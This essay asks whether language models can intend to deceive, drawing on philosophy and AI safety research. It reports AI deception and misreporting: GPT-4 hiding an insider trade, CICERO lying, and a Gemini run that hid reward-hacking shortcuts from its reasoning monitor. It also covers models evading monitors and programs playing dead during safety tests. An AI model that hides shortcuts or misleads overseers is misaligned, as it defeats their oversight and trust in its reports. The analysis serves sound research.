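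Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They start from the idea that a language model is like a photocopier or a library, which passes on what people have written. They think this idea can explain how even new sentences get their meaning, but has more trouble explaining how new names refer. Suppose the kettle chatbot finds an unlisted pallet in the delivery records, starts calling it "Pallet Zed", and uses the name consistently. No person has used that name for that pallet, so the chatbot can't have inherited the reference. If the chatbot intended to refer to the pallet, that would explain the reference. Lederman has since worked with Simon Goldstein on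 what ChatGPT wants, again from an interpretationist starting point.

Interpretationists need behaviour stable enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein mention experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the other role, which looks like learning to see the game from both sides. But small changes in the wording of a request can also change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires.

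A chatbot that makes inconsistent statements might still have intentions, and there are two ways to argue for this. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That would explain why a chatbot lies to one customer and is honest with the next, and an intention can be as brief as a conversation. However, this doesn't remove the inconsistency, because the same agent might have acted differently if the customer had worded the first question slightly differently. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its inconsistent statements are lies. Anyone who claims this needs independent evidence of the goal, since otherwise every inconsistency could be treated as evidence for it.

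Goldstein and Levinstein add that users set an agent's goals and that current agents typically start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Neither fact seems decisive, since people also get many of their aims from others, and someone with severe amnesia can still intend to open a door.

Dennett sees no sharp line between having a purpose and having an intention. A thermostat is at one end of a scale, where talk of its beliefs adds almost nothing to a description of its wiring, and people are at the other. Ward likewise says that an AI system has agency *to the extent* that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to the system adapting robustly to achieve coherent goals in many environments.

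### Would the system still bother?

Ward and colleagues wanted a definition of intention that researchers could apply to real AI systems. Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

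We can apply this to the kettle chatbot with some invented figures. A sale is worth 1. An honest reply leads to a sale with probability 0.20, and saying "only two left" raises that to 0.35 by making the customer believe that stock is low. The false claim also costs 0.01 on average, because some customers complain.

| Reply | As things are | If the customer already believes stock is low |
|---|---|---|
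| "Only two left" | 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34 | 0.35 − 0.01 = 0.34 |
| Honest reply | 0.20 | 0.35 |

As things are, the false claim scores higher than the honest reply. If the customer were certain to believe that stock is low whatever the chatbot said, the honest reply would score slightly higher, and the chatbot would have no reason to make the claim. By this definition, a chatbot that chooses its replies by these scores intends the customer to believe that stock is low. Suppose the claim also makes customers think the shop is popular, which has no effect on sales. Guaranteeing this second belief would leave the scores at 0.34 for the false claim and 0.20 for the honest reply, so the belief is a side effect.

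The full definition compares whole policies and allows for chance:

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU with Y fixed, in settings W, as under π]

The left side is the expected utility of the agent's own policy, π. The right side is the expected utility an alternative policy, π̂, would have if, in a chosen set of circumstances W, certain outcomes Y turned out as they would under π. To exclude side effects, Y and W must contain nothing unnecessary.

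This last requirement has an odd result for the chatbot. Suppose that of every 100 customers, 20 would buy anyway, 15 would buy only if they thought stock was low, and 65 would never buy. If we treat each group as one setting, fixing the belief for the 15 is enough to raise the honest score from 0.20 to 0.35. Fixing it for the other 85 is unnecessary, so the chatbot intentionally causes the belief only in the 15, even though it said the same thing to everyone without knowing which group they were in. We would normally say that a human swindler who did the same intended to fool all 100.

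Researchers usually can't read a system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which researchers guarantee the outcome and check whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that adopts the best policy under every such intervention and departs from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, which they had told to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. The test therefore counts "banana" as intended and "apple" as not. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended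 to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

The shop would face a similar difficulty. If a customer writes "I know there are only two left" and the chatbot doesn't repeat the claim, the reason might be that the customer already believes it. Or the chatbot may have learned to write as people do, and people rarely tell someone what that person has just said. Testers would need to establish the customer's belief less directly, for instance through an earlier remark about empty shelves.

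The test separates an intention from a selected function. Suppose training favoured "only two left" for the reasons in the table, but the chatbot now says it out of habit, even to customers who already think stock is low. The phrase's function is still to sell kettles by making customers believe stock is low, but the chatbot fails the behavioural test.

Passing the test doesn't require much of a mind. A thermostat passes the behavioural version, since it would leave the heater off if the room were guaranteed to stay at 20 degrees. A spreadsheet that held the figures in the table and printed the reply with the higher score would do well on the other version. A follower of Dennett might accept the spreadsheet as a trivial case of intention, while a follower of Anscombe would object that it doesn't know what it is doing. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition may cover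 a very broad range of systems, and they distinguish their notion of intent from intentional mental states. They draw a precise line between the effects that give a system its reason for acting and its other effects, but this doesn't separate systems with minds from those without.

### Everyday words for the inside of a network

Friedman and Duede criticise a method that many researchers use to look for mental states. The researchers list the typical features of a belief, a desire or an intention, and conclude that a model has that mental state if one of its internal states has all the listed features. Friedman and Duede think this is too fragile. In one case they mention, a probe trained to detect truth in affirmative statements failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth.

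Even a reliable probe might detect acceptance rather than belief. A lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court, but she drops it when she decides whether to lend him money. Researchers who probed only her activity during the trial could easily mistake her acceptance for belief. The same could happen with a chatbot that treated "only two left" as true during a sales pitch but gave a warehouse manager the correct figure.

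Friedman and Duede's remedy is to study behaviour first, across many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and amounts of earlier text. They compare this with research on electric fish. Biologists missed a filtering mechanism when they applied signals to the fish's whole body, and found it only after watching the fish hunt and imitating the more local signals that prey produce. The comparison supports using behaviour to decide what to look for inside a system. It doesn't show that studying behaviour can replace that search, and they don't claim it does. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about studying a system's internals, because researchers have complete access to a network's activity and nothing comparable for a human brain.

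### Do words need an intention behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean something on a particular occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." They think most people would call her statement false, because she was talking about the animal. Without her intention to talk about the animal, nothing would settle which kind of bat the sentence was about. They extend the argument to all words, since any sound could have had a different meaning and a speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions.

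Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require speakers to think about any of this. An intention can be implicit, and Sita's consists in the fact that her thought about the animal explains what she says. But this requirement is so modest that whether a model has implicit intentions becomes an empirical question, and their reasons for denying that it does are weaker than their reasons for the first premise.

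Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes the letters of "bat" the same way whichever meaning is relevant. That is true when the word enters the network, but Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later layers update the encoding to reflect the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit intention a model had would be to predict the next one. This doesn't fit the kettle chatbot, whose later training rewarded purchases.

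Other philosophers reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a word can get its reference from its history in a community. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still use his name to talk about him, and a model that has learned the name from human writing might do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that someone who picks up a name from others must intend to keep its reference. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor.

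*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* also treats chatbots' words as meaningful, despite its doubts about their commitments. It notes that the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication requires even more than an aim to influence what the hearer believes, because the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise that aim. A swindler often needs the customer not to recognise his aim. A chatbot could therefore intend to create a false belief without having all the intentions that Grice thought communication involves.

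Goldstein and Levinstein separate whether a model's words have meaning from whether it has a mind, since someone with a mind could recite French sentences phonetically without knowing any French. If words can keep their public meaning in such cases, then when a chatbot tells a customer there are "only two left" and the warehouse is full, the sentence is false whether or not the chatbot intends anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the chatbot's sentence strictly means anything, but they accept that people can acquire true beliefs from such outputs, and a customer could presumably acquire a false one the same way.

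## Can a system deceive without intending to?

If a customer reads "only two left" in a chatbot's reply while the warehouse is full, she may form a false belief whether or not the chatbot intended anything. Many philosophers think deception requires an intention to mislead, so without one they would call her mistaken but not deceived. Biologists use the word more broadly, applying it to insects and even to orchids that attract males by resembling female wasps.

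### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

In a 1986 book on deceit in people and animals, Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson set out several levels of deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adapts to AI systems. The lowest level is passive deception, in which an animal deceives by its appearance alone. A stick insect looks like a twig to a hungry bird, and it can't stop looking like one. The paper compares this to an image generator that developers train against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Once the generator can fool the second network, it does so without deciding to on any particular occasion.

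Conditioned deception depends on the circumstances, but an instinct or a learned habit is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when something threatens it. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. Its owner believed something false, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. Mitchell put instincts and learned habits on separate levels. The adapted scheme merges them because it is unclear which behaviour of a language model would count as innate. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice also fits this category, since it probably has no aim concerning what Alice believes.

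In tactical deception, an agent acts to affect someone else's state of mind. For example, a poker player with a weak hand raises the bet so that her opponent will think her hand is strong and fold. She wouldn't raise if she thought he had seen her cards.

One way to test whether the dog's whining is conditioned or tactical is to see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, since the dog may have learned that whining at a frowning owner doesn't work. Better evidence that the whining is tactical would be a response to a sign of disbelief the dog had never seen before.

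### Signals that misinform

A white wall looks red under a red lamp, and people may think it is red, but the wall isn't deceiving them. A definition of deception that leaves out intentions therefore has to exclude the wall while still including cases like the stick insect, which predators mistake for a twig.

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms started from the idea that a signal carries information by changing the probabilities of different states of the world. It misinforms if it makes something false more probable. It deceives if it does this systematically, in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. For example, some female fireflies imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, and eat the males that arrive.

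Suppose that 5 per cent of all products in online shops are nearly sold out, but 60 per cent of those described as "only two left" are. The phrase then raises the probability of low stock from 5 to 60 per cent, so it misinforms the customer if the warehouse is full. But this result depends on which uses of the phrase we count. If one chatbot says "only two left" about every kettle, its own messages carry no information about stock, because the phrase doesn't change the probability that a kettle is nearly sold out. The chatbot can mislead customers only because other shops use the phrase more honestly, just as the firefly's trick works only because many such flashes come from potential mates.

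Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte proposed a different definition in 2018, on which a deceptive signal has the *function* of misinforming. The signal exists because it misinformed, even if the sender gained nothing and the receiver lost nothing. This improves on Skyrms's definition. A tale about a monster in the village pond may survive for generations because children believe it, and it deceives them even though it keeps them from drowning. The definition also explains the difference between the stick insect and the wall. Stick insects look like twigs partly because birds mistake them for twigs, but no such mistake explains why the wall looks red.

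By this definition the kettle chatbot deceives its customers if misinforming them is a selected function of "only two left". But a definition that relies on history has trouble with new lies. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes one by CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game *Diplomacy*. CICERO's infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a human player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Presumably no process had selected that particular excuse for its success in fooling people, yet a person who invented the same excuse would plainly be lying the first time they used it.

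It doesn't follow that CICERO intended to mislead anyone. It had learned from messages between human players, who do sometimes leave a game to talk to their girlfriends, so it may have been imitating them.

### Definitions with and without intentions

Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it regularly gives others false beliefs as a means to something other than telling the truth. They say an AI system need not literally have beliefs or goals to meet this definition. For reducing risk, they think what matters is whether the system shows patterns of behaviour that we would call deceptive in a human.

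Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, draw on the biology of signals. In their definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit.
2. The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
3. What the receiver believes conflicts with what the sender believes.

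The definition avoids attributing intentions to a model and focuses on what the model's signals cause. But its third condition still attributes a belief to the sender, so the definition does not avoid mental states entirely.

The philosopher James Mahon gives a traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues adapted this definition for AI. They required only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true, rather than believe it is false. They also defined belief and intention by how a system's behaviour would change in different circumstances. A system could therefore deceive in their sense without having intentions in Anscombe's or Bratman's sense.

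### Mistakes, inventions and flattery

Suppose a delivery of kettles arrives overnight and nobody updates the stock record. The chatbot consults the record, says "only two left", and sells a kettle. Definitions that require an intention rightly exclude this honest mistake. Artiga and Paternotte's definition also excludes it, if training kept the habit of repeating the record because the record is usually right. But if the shop's records always lag behind its deliveries, Skyrms's definition would wrongly count the errors as deception, because they are systematic, help the shop, and cost some customers money.

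Chen and colleagues also exclude the mistake, because the chatbot and the customer agree about the stock, but they can do this only by treating the chatbot as having a belief. Their third condition also allows the receiver's belief to be true, an odd consequence that they accept. If the record shows fifty kettles but thieves have taken all but two, a chatbot that says "only two left" to hurry the customer has told her the truth by accident. Most people would call that a failed attempt at deception.

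Models also hallucinate, meaning they invent things such as references to articles that don't exist. Chen and colleagues treat a hallucination as an ordinary error when the model simply lacks the information, even if it happens to please a user. They count it as deception when it passes three tests: the false content becomes more likely as its benefit to the system grows, it recurs reliably in similar contexts, and controlled experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do.

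On this view, the same habit can start as an error and become deceptive. A model may first learn to write plausible references because its training documents are full of them. If raters then reward answers whose references they haven't checked, training strengthens the habit because people believe the references. This can happen without any change in the model's aims.

Park and colleagues likewise exclude false statements that a model makes by accident. They do count repeating common misconceptions as deception, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, because the model is imitating text instead of pursuing truth. This is hard to reconcile with their definition. A model that repeats the claim matches its training text just as well whether or not anyone believes it, so the reader's false belief is a by-product, not a means to anything. And if imitation is enough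 for deception, many of the references that models invent should count too.

Flattery is harder to classify. Chatbots tend to agree with users, and both surveys count this as deception. Suppose a user submits a dull poem, the model calls it brilliant, and the user rates the reply highly. If users reward praise because they believe it, then part of the praise's function is to misinform them. But people also enjoy compliments they don't believe, and praise rewarded for that reason would not have the function of misinforming anyone. Developers could investigate this by telling some raters that the model praises every poem and checking whether their ratings fall.

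Under definitions that require an intention, a model that flatters a user about a poem deceives only if it aims to influence what the user believes. That seems right for a model that has only learned to be agreeable, but a user who submits the poem to publishers because of the praise is no better off than if the model had intended to deceive.

### Speaking without concern for the truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true, and called such speech "bullshit". His example was a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers. The orator doesn't much mind what the audience believes about American history, but he wants them to think he is a patriot. Frankfurt's speaker may therefore hide what he is doing without saying anything he believes to be false.

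Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguished a "soft" kind, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from a "hard" kind, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They argued that ChatGPT's output is at least the soft kind, and that it is the hard kind if we can attribute intentions to a system based on how people designed it. The argument for indifference relies on these models learning to produce likely text. It is weaker for models whose later training has rewarded correct answers, because the truth of an answer then helps to explain why they give it.

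The kettle chatbot without access to stock records is a clear case of indifference, because it says "only two left" however many kettles are in the warehouse. Even if it intended to make customers believe this, it would not be a deceiver under Mahon's definition, because it doesn't believe the claim is false. That definition is too narrow, since a human salesman who said the same thing without checking would be deceiving his customers. He is a deceiver under Ward's version, and the chatbot would be too if it had the intention.

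Chen and colleagues say that indifferent speech becomes deception when the false beliefs it causes reliably benefit the speaker, which is the right result for the kettle chatbot. But their formal conditions don't clearly imply that result, because the chatbot has no belief about the stock for the customer's belief to conflict with. Replacing their third condition with a requirement that the customer's belief be false would solve this problem, but it would also count as deception some honest mistakes, which the current condition excludes. The definition would then also have to require that the signal persists *because* it misinforms.

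Functional and intentional definitions of deception are both useful in practice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* excludes flattery from its main subject because developers can measure it with ordinary tests and reduce it with further training. A system that planned to mislead its developers, however, might behave well during those tests. A functional definition therefore works for protecting customers from false beliefs, but predicting how a system will respond to being tested also requires knowing about its intentions.

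### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

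Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any production model. By the end of the run, words associated with shortcuts were 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but the features of solutions that go with shortcuts were 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

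If the 26 per cent roughly reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The related words fell much more steeply than the openly mentioned shortcuts, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or about ones it considered and didn't take.

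Selection could produce this result without any intention to conceal. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, mentioning it costs 0.2, and honest work succeeds half the time. The average rewards are then:

- shortcut without a mention: 1
- shortcut with a mention: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- honest work: 0.5

Training would favour shortcuts over honest work and silence over openness, the two changes that Google observed. The model already took about one shortcut in nine without comment, so training didn't have to produce silence from scratch. The advantage of silence could also have been small. The odds of a silent shortcut against an open one grew from 11.2 : 88.8 to 36.4 : 63.6, a factor of about 4.5. If each round of training raised those odds by 1 per cent, this growth would take about 152 rounds, since 1.01¹⁵² ≈ 4.5.

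Much simpler systems can hide in this way. Park and colleagues mention self-copying programs that evolved to play dead during a safety test, which would otherwise have eliminated the fastest-copying variants. The variants that played dead survived without needing to know what a test was.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a closer parallel. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, but a reflex seems more likely in such a narrow task. The paper takes the same view of models that obscure their reasoning because training rewards them for it.

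Was the failure to mention shortcuts in Google's run at least functional deception? It could certainly misinform a reader. Suppose that 20 per cent of solutions used a shortcut at the start and about 25 per cent at the end. A reader who assumed that no mention meant no shortcut would have been wrong about 3 per cent of the time at first and about 11 per cent later.

It is less certain that training kept the silence *because* it misinformed anyone. If an automatic filter looked for certain words, leaving them out avoided the penalty without causing any wrong judgement. If a second model read the reasoning to decide whether the solution was a cheat, silence avoided the penalty by making that model decide wrongly. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow the receiver of a deceptive signal to be an evaluation system, so they could count the second case as deception even if no human read the reasoning.

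### What would show an intention to conceal?

The silence may still be intentional, even though selection could produce it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) draws on a theory in which training strengthens or weakens "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence what it does. A reflex to leave out certain words and a plan to hide something from a grader are both cognitive patterns. If both led to the same silence, they would earn the same reward, and training would strengthen whichever was present.

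Better measurements of training would not by themselves settle whether a system intended to deceive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In a case like Google's, the method might show how much of the silence came from the penalty. But researchers would need to distinguish planned silence from habitual silence before they could measure how each spreads.

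The most direct evidence would be a sentence in the reasoning such as "I had better not mention this, or they will notice". But a penalty on mentioning shortcuts discourages such sentences. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Researchers could instead change what the model believes about its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a post by vigji (2026), describes a method that Apollo Research and OpenAI developed for a related question. They trained models on invented documents about what the grader and another authority, such as the law, each favor, then observed which one the models followed. Vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect they had found.

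Researchers could adapt this test by teaching one copy of the shortcut-taking model that its grader wants it to disclose shortcuts, and another copy that the grader objects to shortcuts. If only the second copy kept quiet, its silence would depend on information about the grader, as a bluff depends on what the opponent knows. If the silence were a fixed reflex, both copies would keep quiet. Even if only the second did, it might be aiming only at a high score, with no concern for what the grader believes.

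To separate those aims, researchers could tell the model on some occasions that only a word filter will check its work, and on others that a person will read both the reasoning and the code. A model that had merely learned to avoid penalised words would leave out the same words each time and do nothing more. That habit would not explain a model that also added a false comment to the code to make the shortcut look like honest work, if it did so only when told that a person would read its work and had never been rewarded for such comments.

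## Does the evidence show that models intend to deceive?

Since 2023, researchers have had examples of a model writing in its reasoning that it must hide something. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, published that year, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn told GPT-4 to act as an automated trader at an imaginary firm. A manager told it that the firm needed a better quarter, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. In some runs GPT-4 bought the shares and then left out the tip when the manager asked about the trade, although nobody had told it to lie. Its reasoning in one run included the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information".

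GPT-4 learned to write from a vast amount of text, presumably including many stories about traders who hide their misconduct. It might have written that sentence the way it would write a line for a character in a novel, and the transcript alone can't rule this out.

### The chimpanzee and the orange

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people took this as an invented phrase, but she could have been naming the water and then the bird.

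The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Nim may have learned only that more signing brought food sooner.

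Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think research on scheming has some of the same faults. It relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control conditions, and researchers seldom state what a more ordinary explanation would predict. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then counted it as scheming when it disabled a means of oversight. A model that simply followed instructions might have done the same. Summerfield and his colleagues also distinguish a capability from a propensity, which is a tendency to use it. Thilo Hagendorff found that newer language models were much better than older ones at tasks that called for deceiving someone, but the tasks specified what the models should achieve, so his results show a capability.

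The comparison with apes is a good argument for better experiments, but it gives no reason to expect that models don't intend to deceive. Summerfield and his co-authors point out that AI systems, which are not human, did eventually master language, and they think the risks from scheming should be taken seriously. Unlike Terrace, experimenters can return a language model to exactly the same state as often as they like and change one sentence of its next input.

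### A secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used this advantage to look for ordinary explanations of apparent deception. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and then deny it, which would look like a cover-up even though the second toss didn't depend on the first.

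Shkolnikov identified four mistaken inferences that could make a language model look deceptive, and tested each on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Because the models are open, Shkolnikov could measure how probable each answer was before the software sampled one.

The first mistake is to treat a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it made the choice earlier. Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he then asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Every run contained the same text up to that question, so the network was in the same state each time. If one run then produced a 3 and another a 7, the difference cannot have come from an earlier secret choice.

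The models consistently stuck to a secret choice once the conversation included one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. In another version, the software drew a choice and added it to the conversation, and the models stuck to it about 99 per cent of the time. They also gave reasons for choices that had been drawn at random.

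This changes how to interpret an earlier result from Yifan Luo and colleagues, who asked models about a secret choice at several points in a guessing game and took the changing answers to show a drifting belief. In Shkolnikov's version, the answers changed when no choice existed and almost never when one did. A model that contradicts its earlier account of a secret may therefore not be lying, because there may have been no secret.

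A model may still settle on something before writing it down. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for a rhyming word active before it began a line of verse, and altering them changed the line. Because the researchers intervened on the earlier state, this is much stronger evidence of a plan than asking the model afterwards what it had planned. A model that writes private reasoning before "DONE" may also record a choice there, so its later report could be accurate.

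### An unlucky draw

The second mistake is to assume that the answer a model gave was always the one it assigned the higher probability. Shkolnikov gave the models a log of twenty events at a factory and asked questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. Sometimes a model assigned the true answer the higher probability, but the software that sampled from those probabilities drew the false one.

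With ordinary settings, the software often excludes improbable answers. The false answer was still possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one reply in five was false. Shkolnikov then replaced the models' own random choice with a coin toss between "Yes" and "No", which gave the false answer about 53 per cent of the time. Someone reading only the transcripts could not have told these errors from lies.

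Random sampling is a reasonable explanation for a single startling transcript, but a poor one for a model that gives the same false answer in most of its runs. Chance matters more in long tasks, because each word the model produces becomes part of the text it responds to. If Alpha evades one question by chance, its later evasions may follow from the first.

### What Amy knows

The third mistake is to assume that a model that favours a false answer does so *because* the answer would mislead someone. The model may instead have misunderstood the question. Researchers can look for a motive to mislead, like a bluffing poker player's, by changing what the other party knows.

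Shkolnikov did this in a version of the trading scenario. The text stated that Alpha had received a tip and bought the shares, and that Alpha's manager, Amy, was going to ask about it. In one condition Amy knew nothing about where the trade had come from. In the other she had already seen the tip. Concealment made no difference to Alpha's profits in either condition. The measure was

q = P(concealing answer) / [P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer)].

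If the concealing answer had a probability of 0.6 and the truthful one 0.2, q would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When Amy did not know about the tip, q rose by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

Averaging obscures a large difference between two forms of the question. To conceal the tip, a model would have to answer "No" when asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement, but "Yes" when asked whether it had been unaware of the merger until then.

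| Model | Rise in concealment when "No" conceals | Rise when "Yes" conceals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 59 points | 8 points | 33 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 25 points | 1 point | 13 points |

A model that was trying to keep Amy from finding out should do so whichever word that required. One explanation for the difference between the columns is that Amy's ignorance made both concealment and the word "No" more likely. If these two effects added together, they would reinforce each other in the first column and oppose each other in the second. Half the difference between the columns, about 25 points for Gemma and 12 for Qwen, would then be the effect on the word, and the averages of 33 and 13 would be the effect on concealment. Questions of the second form are also harder to follow, which could have masked part of a real effect.

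The averages have another possible explanation. The sentence telling the models that Amy knew about the tip also repeated that Alpha had heard about the merger early. That reminder alone might have made the truthful answer more probable. A fairer comparison would include the reminder in both conditions, for instance by saying in one that a colleague who would never read Alpha's report knew about the tip. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up with different descriptions of what Amy knew, but it did not establish that the models were responding to what she would come to believe.

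The experiment is still better evidence of a motive to mislead than the original transcripts are, because it changed the fact that should matter and the models' preferences changed in the expected direction. The evidence is moderate for Gemma and weak for Qwen.

Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns, and varied whether concealment would save or lose the profits. A model pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment loses money. In questions where "No" concealed the tip, the objective raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points when concealment saved the profits and by 3 points when it lost them. The figures for Qwen were 9 and 4. Perhaps the models were imitating traders who talk about maximising returns. But they also failed checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so the result is weak evidence of what they were pursuing.

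### Who thought of it?

The fourth mistake is to assume that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. Shkolnikov compared two prompts that both gave Alpha an objective and a reason to hide the tip. One of them also supplied the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

The gap remained when the models could reason before answering. In about 87 per cent of those runs, however, the models had stated the answer in their reasoning before the measurement. When Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off just before the answer appeared, the gap was 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. Unlike the experiment on what Amy knew, this one was not preregistered, so Shkolnikov had more freedom to choose the analysis afterwards.

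A large gap is unsurprising, because a direct instruction usually has more effect than a motive. An employee whose boss tells her to hide something will probably hide it more often than one who would merely benefit from hiding it. The experiment shows that giving these models the objective and circumstances was not equivalent to giving them the tactic, but they may still have been able to think of it themselves, as Shkolnikov says.

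The employee who deceives on her boss's orders also intends to deceive. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows for this, since it requires an intent to mislead but lets the objective come from outside. The fourth mistake is therefore about who came up with the strategy, and avoiding it doesn't settle whether the deception was intended.

Shkolnikov then argues that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective belongs to a model, because training, the prompt and the surrounding software can already explain the behaviour. People could not meet this standard either, since their aims also have outside causes. Training might cause a model to deceive by giving it an aim, so a complete causal history of the behaviour doesn't show that the model lacks one.

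### A broken chain of names

If prompts that supply a motive make the results ambiguous, researchers could try prompts that supply none. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of people and who could contact whom, then asked whether a message could get from one person to another. For example, if Ann can contact Ben and Ben can contact Carla, a message can get from Ann to Carla. The chain of contacts was either complete or missing a link.

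Their "deceptive intention" score compares success on the two kinds of chain:

intention score = log [ P(correct | complete chain) / P(correct | broken chain) ].

A model with no hidden preference should do equally well on both and so score zero. Wu and his co-authors also asked every question in a reversed form, so a general preference for "Yes" would cancel out. Their "deceptive behaviour" score is the probability that a model gets a long question wrong but answers a shorter, related question correctly in the same conversation. They take the answer to the shorter question to reveal what the model believes.

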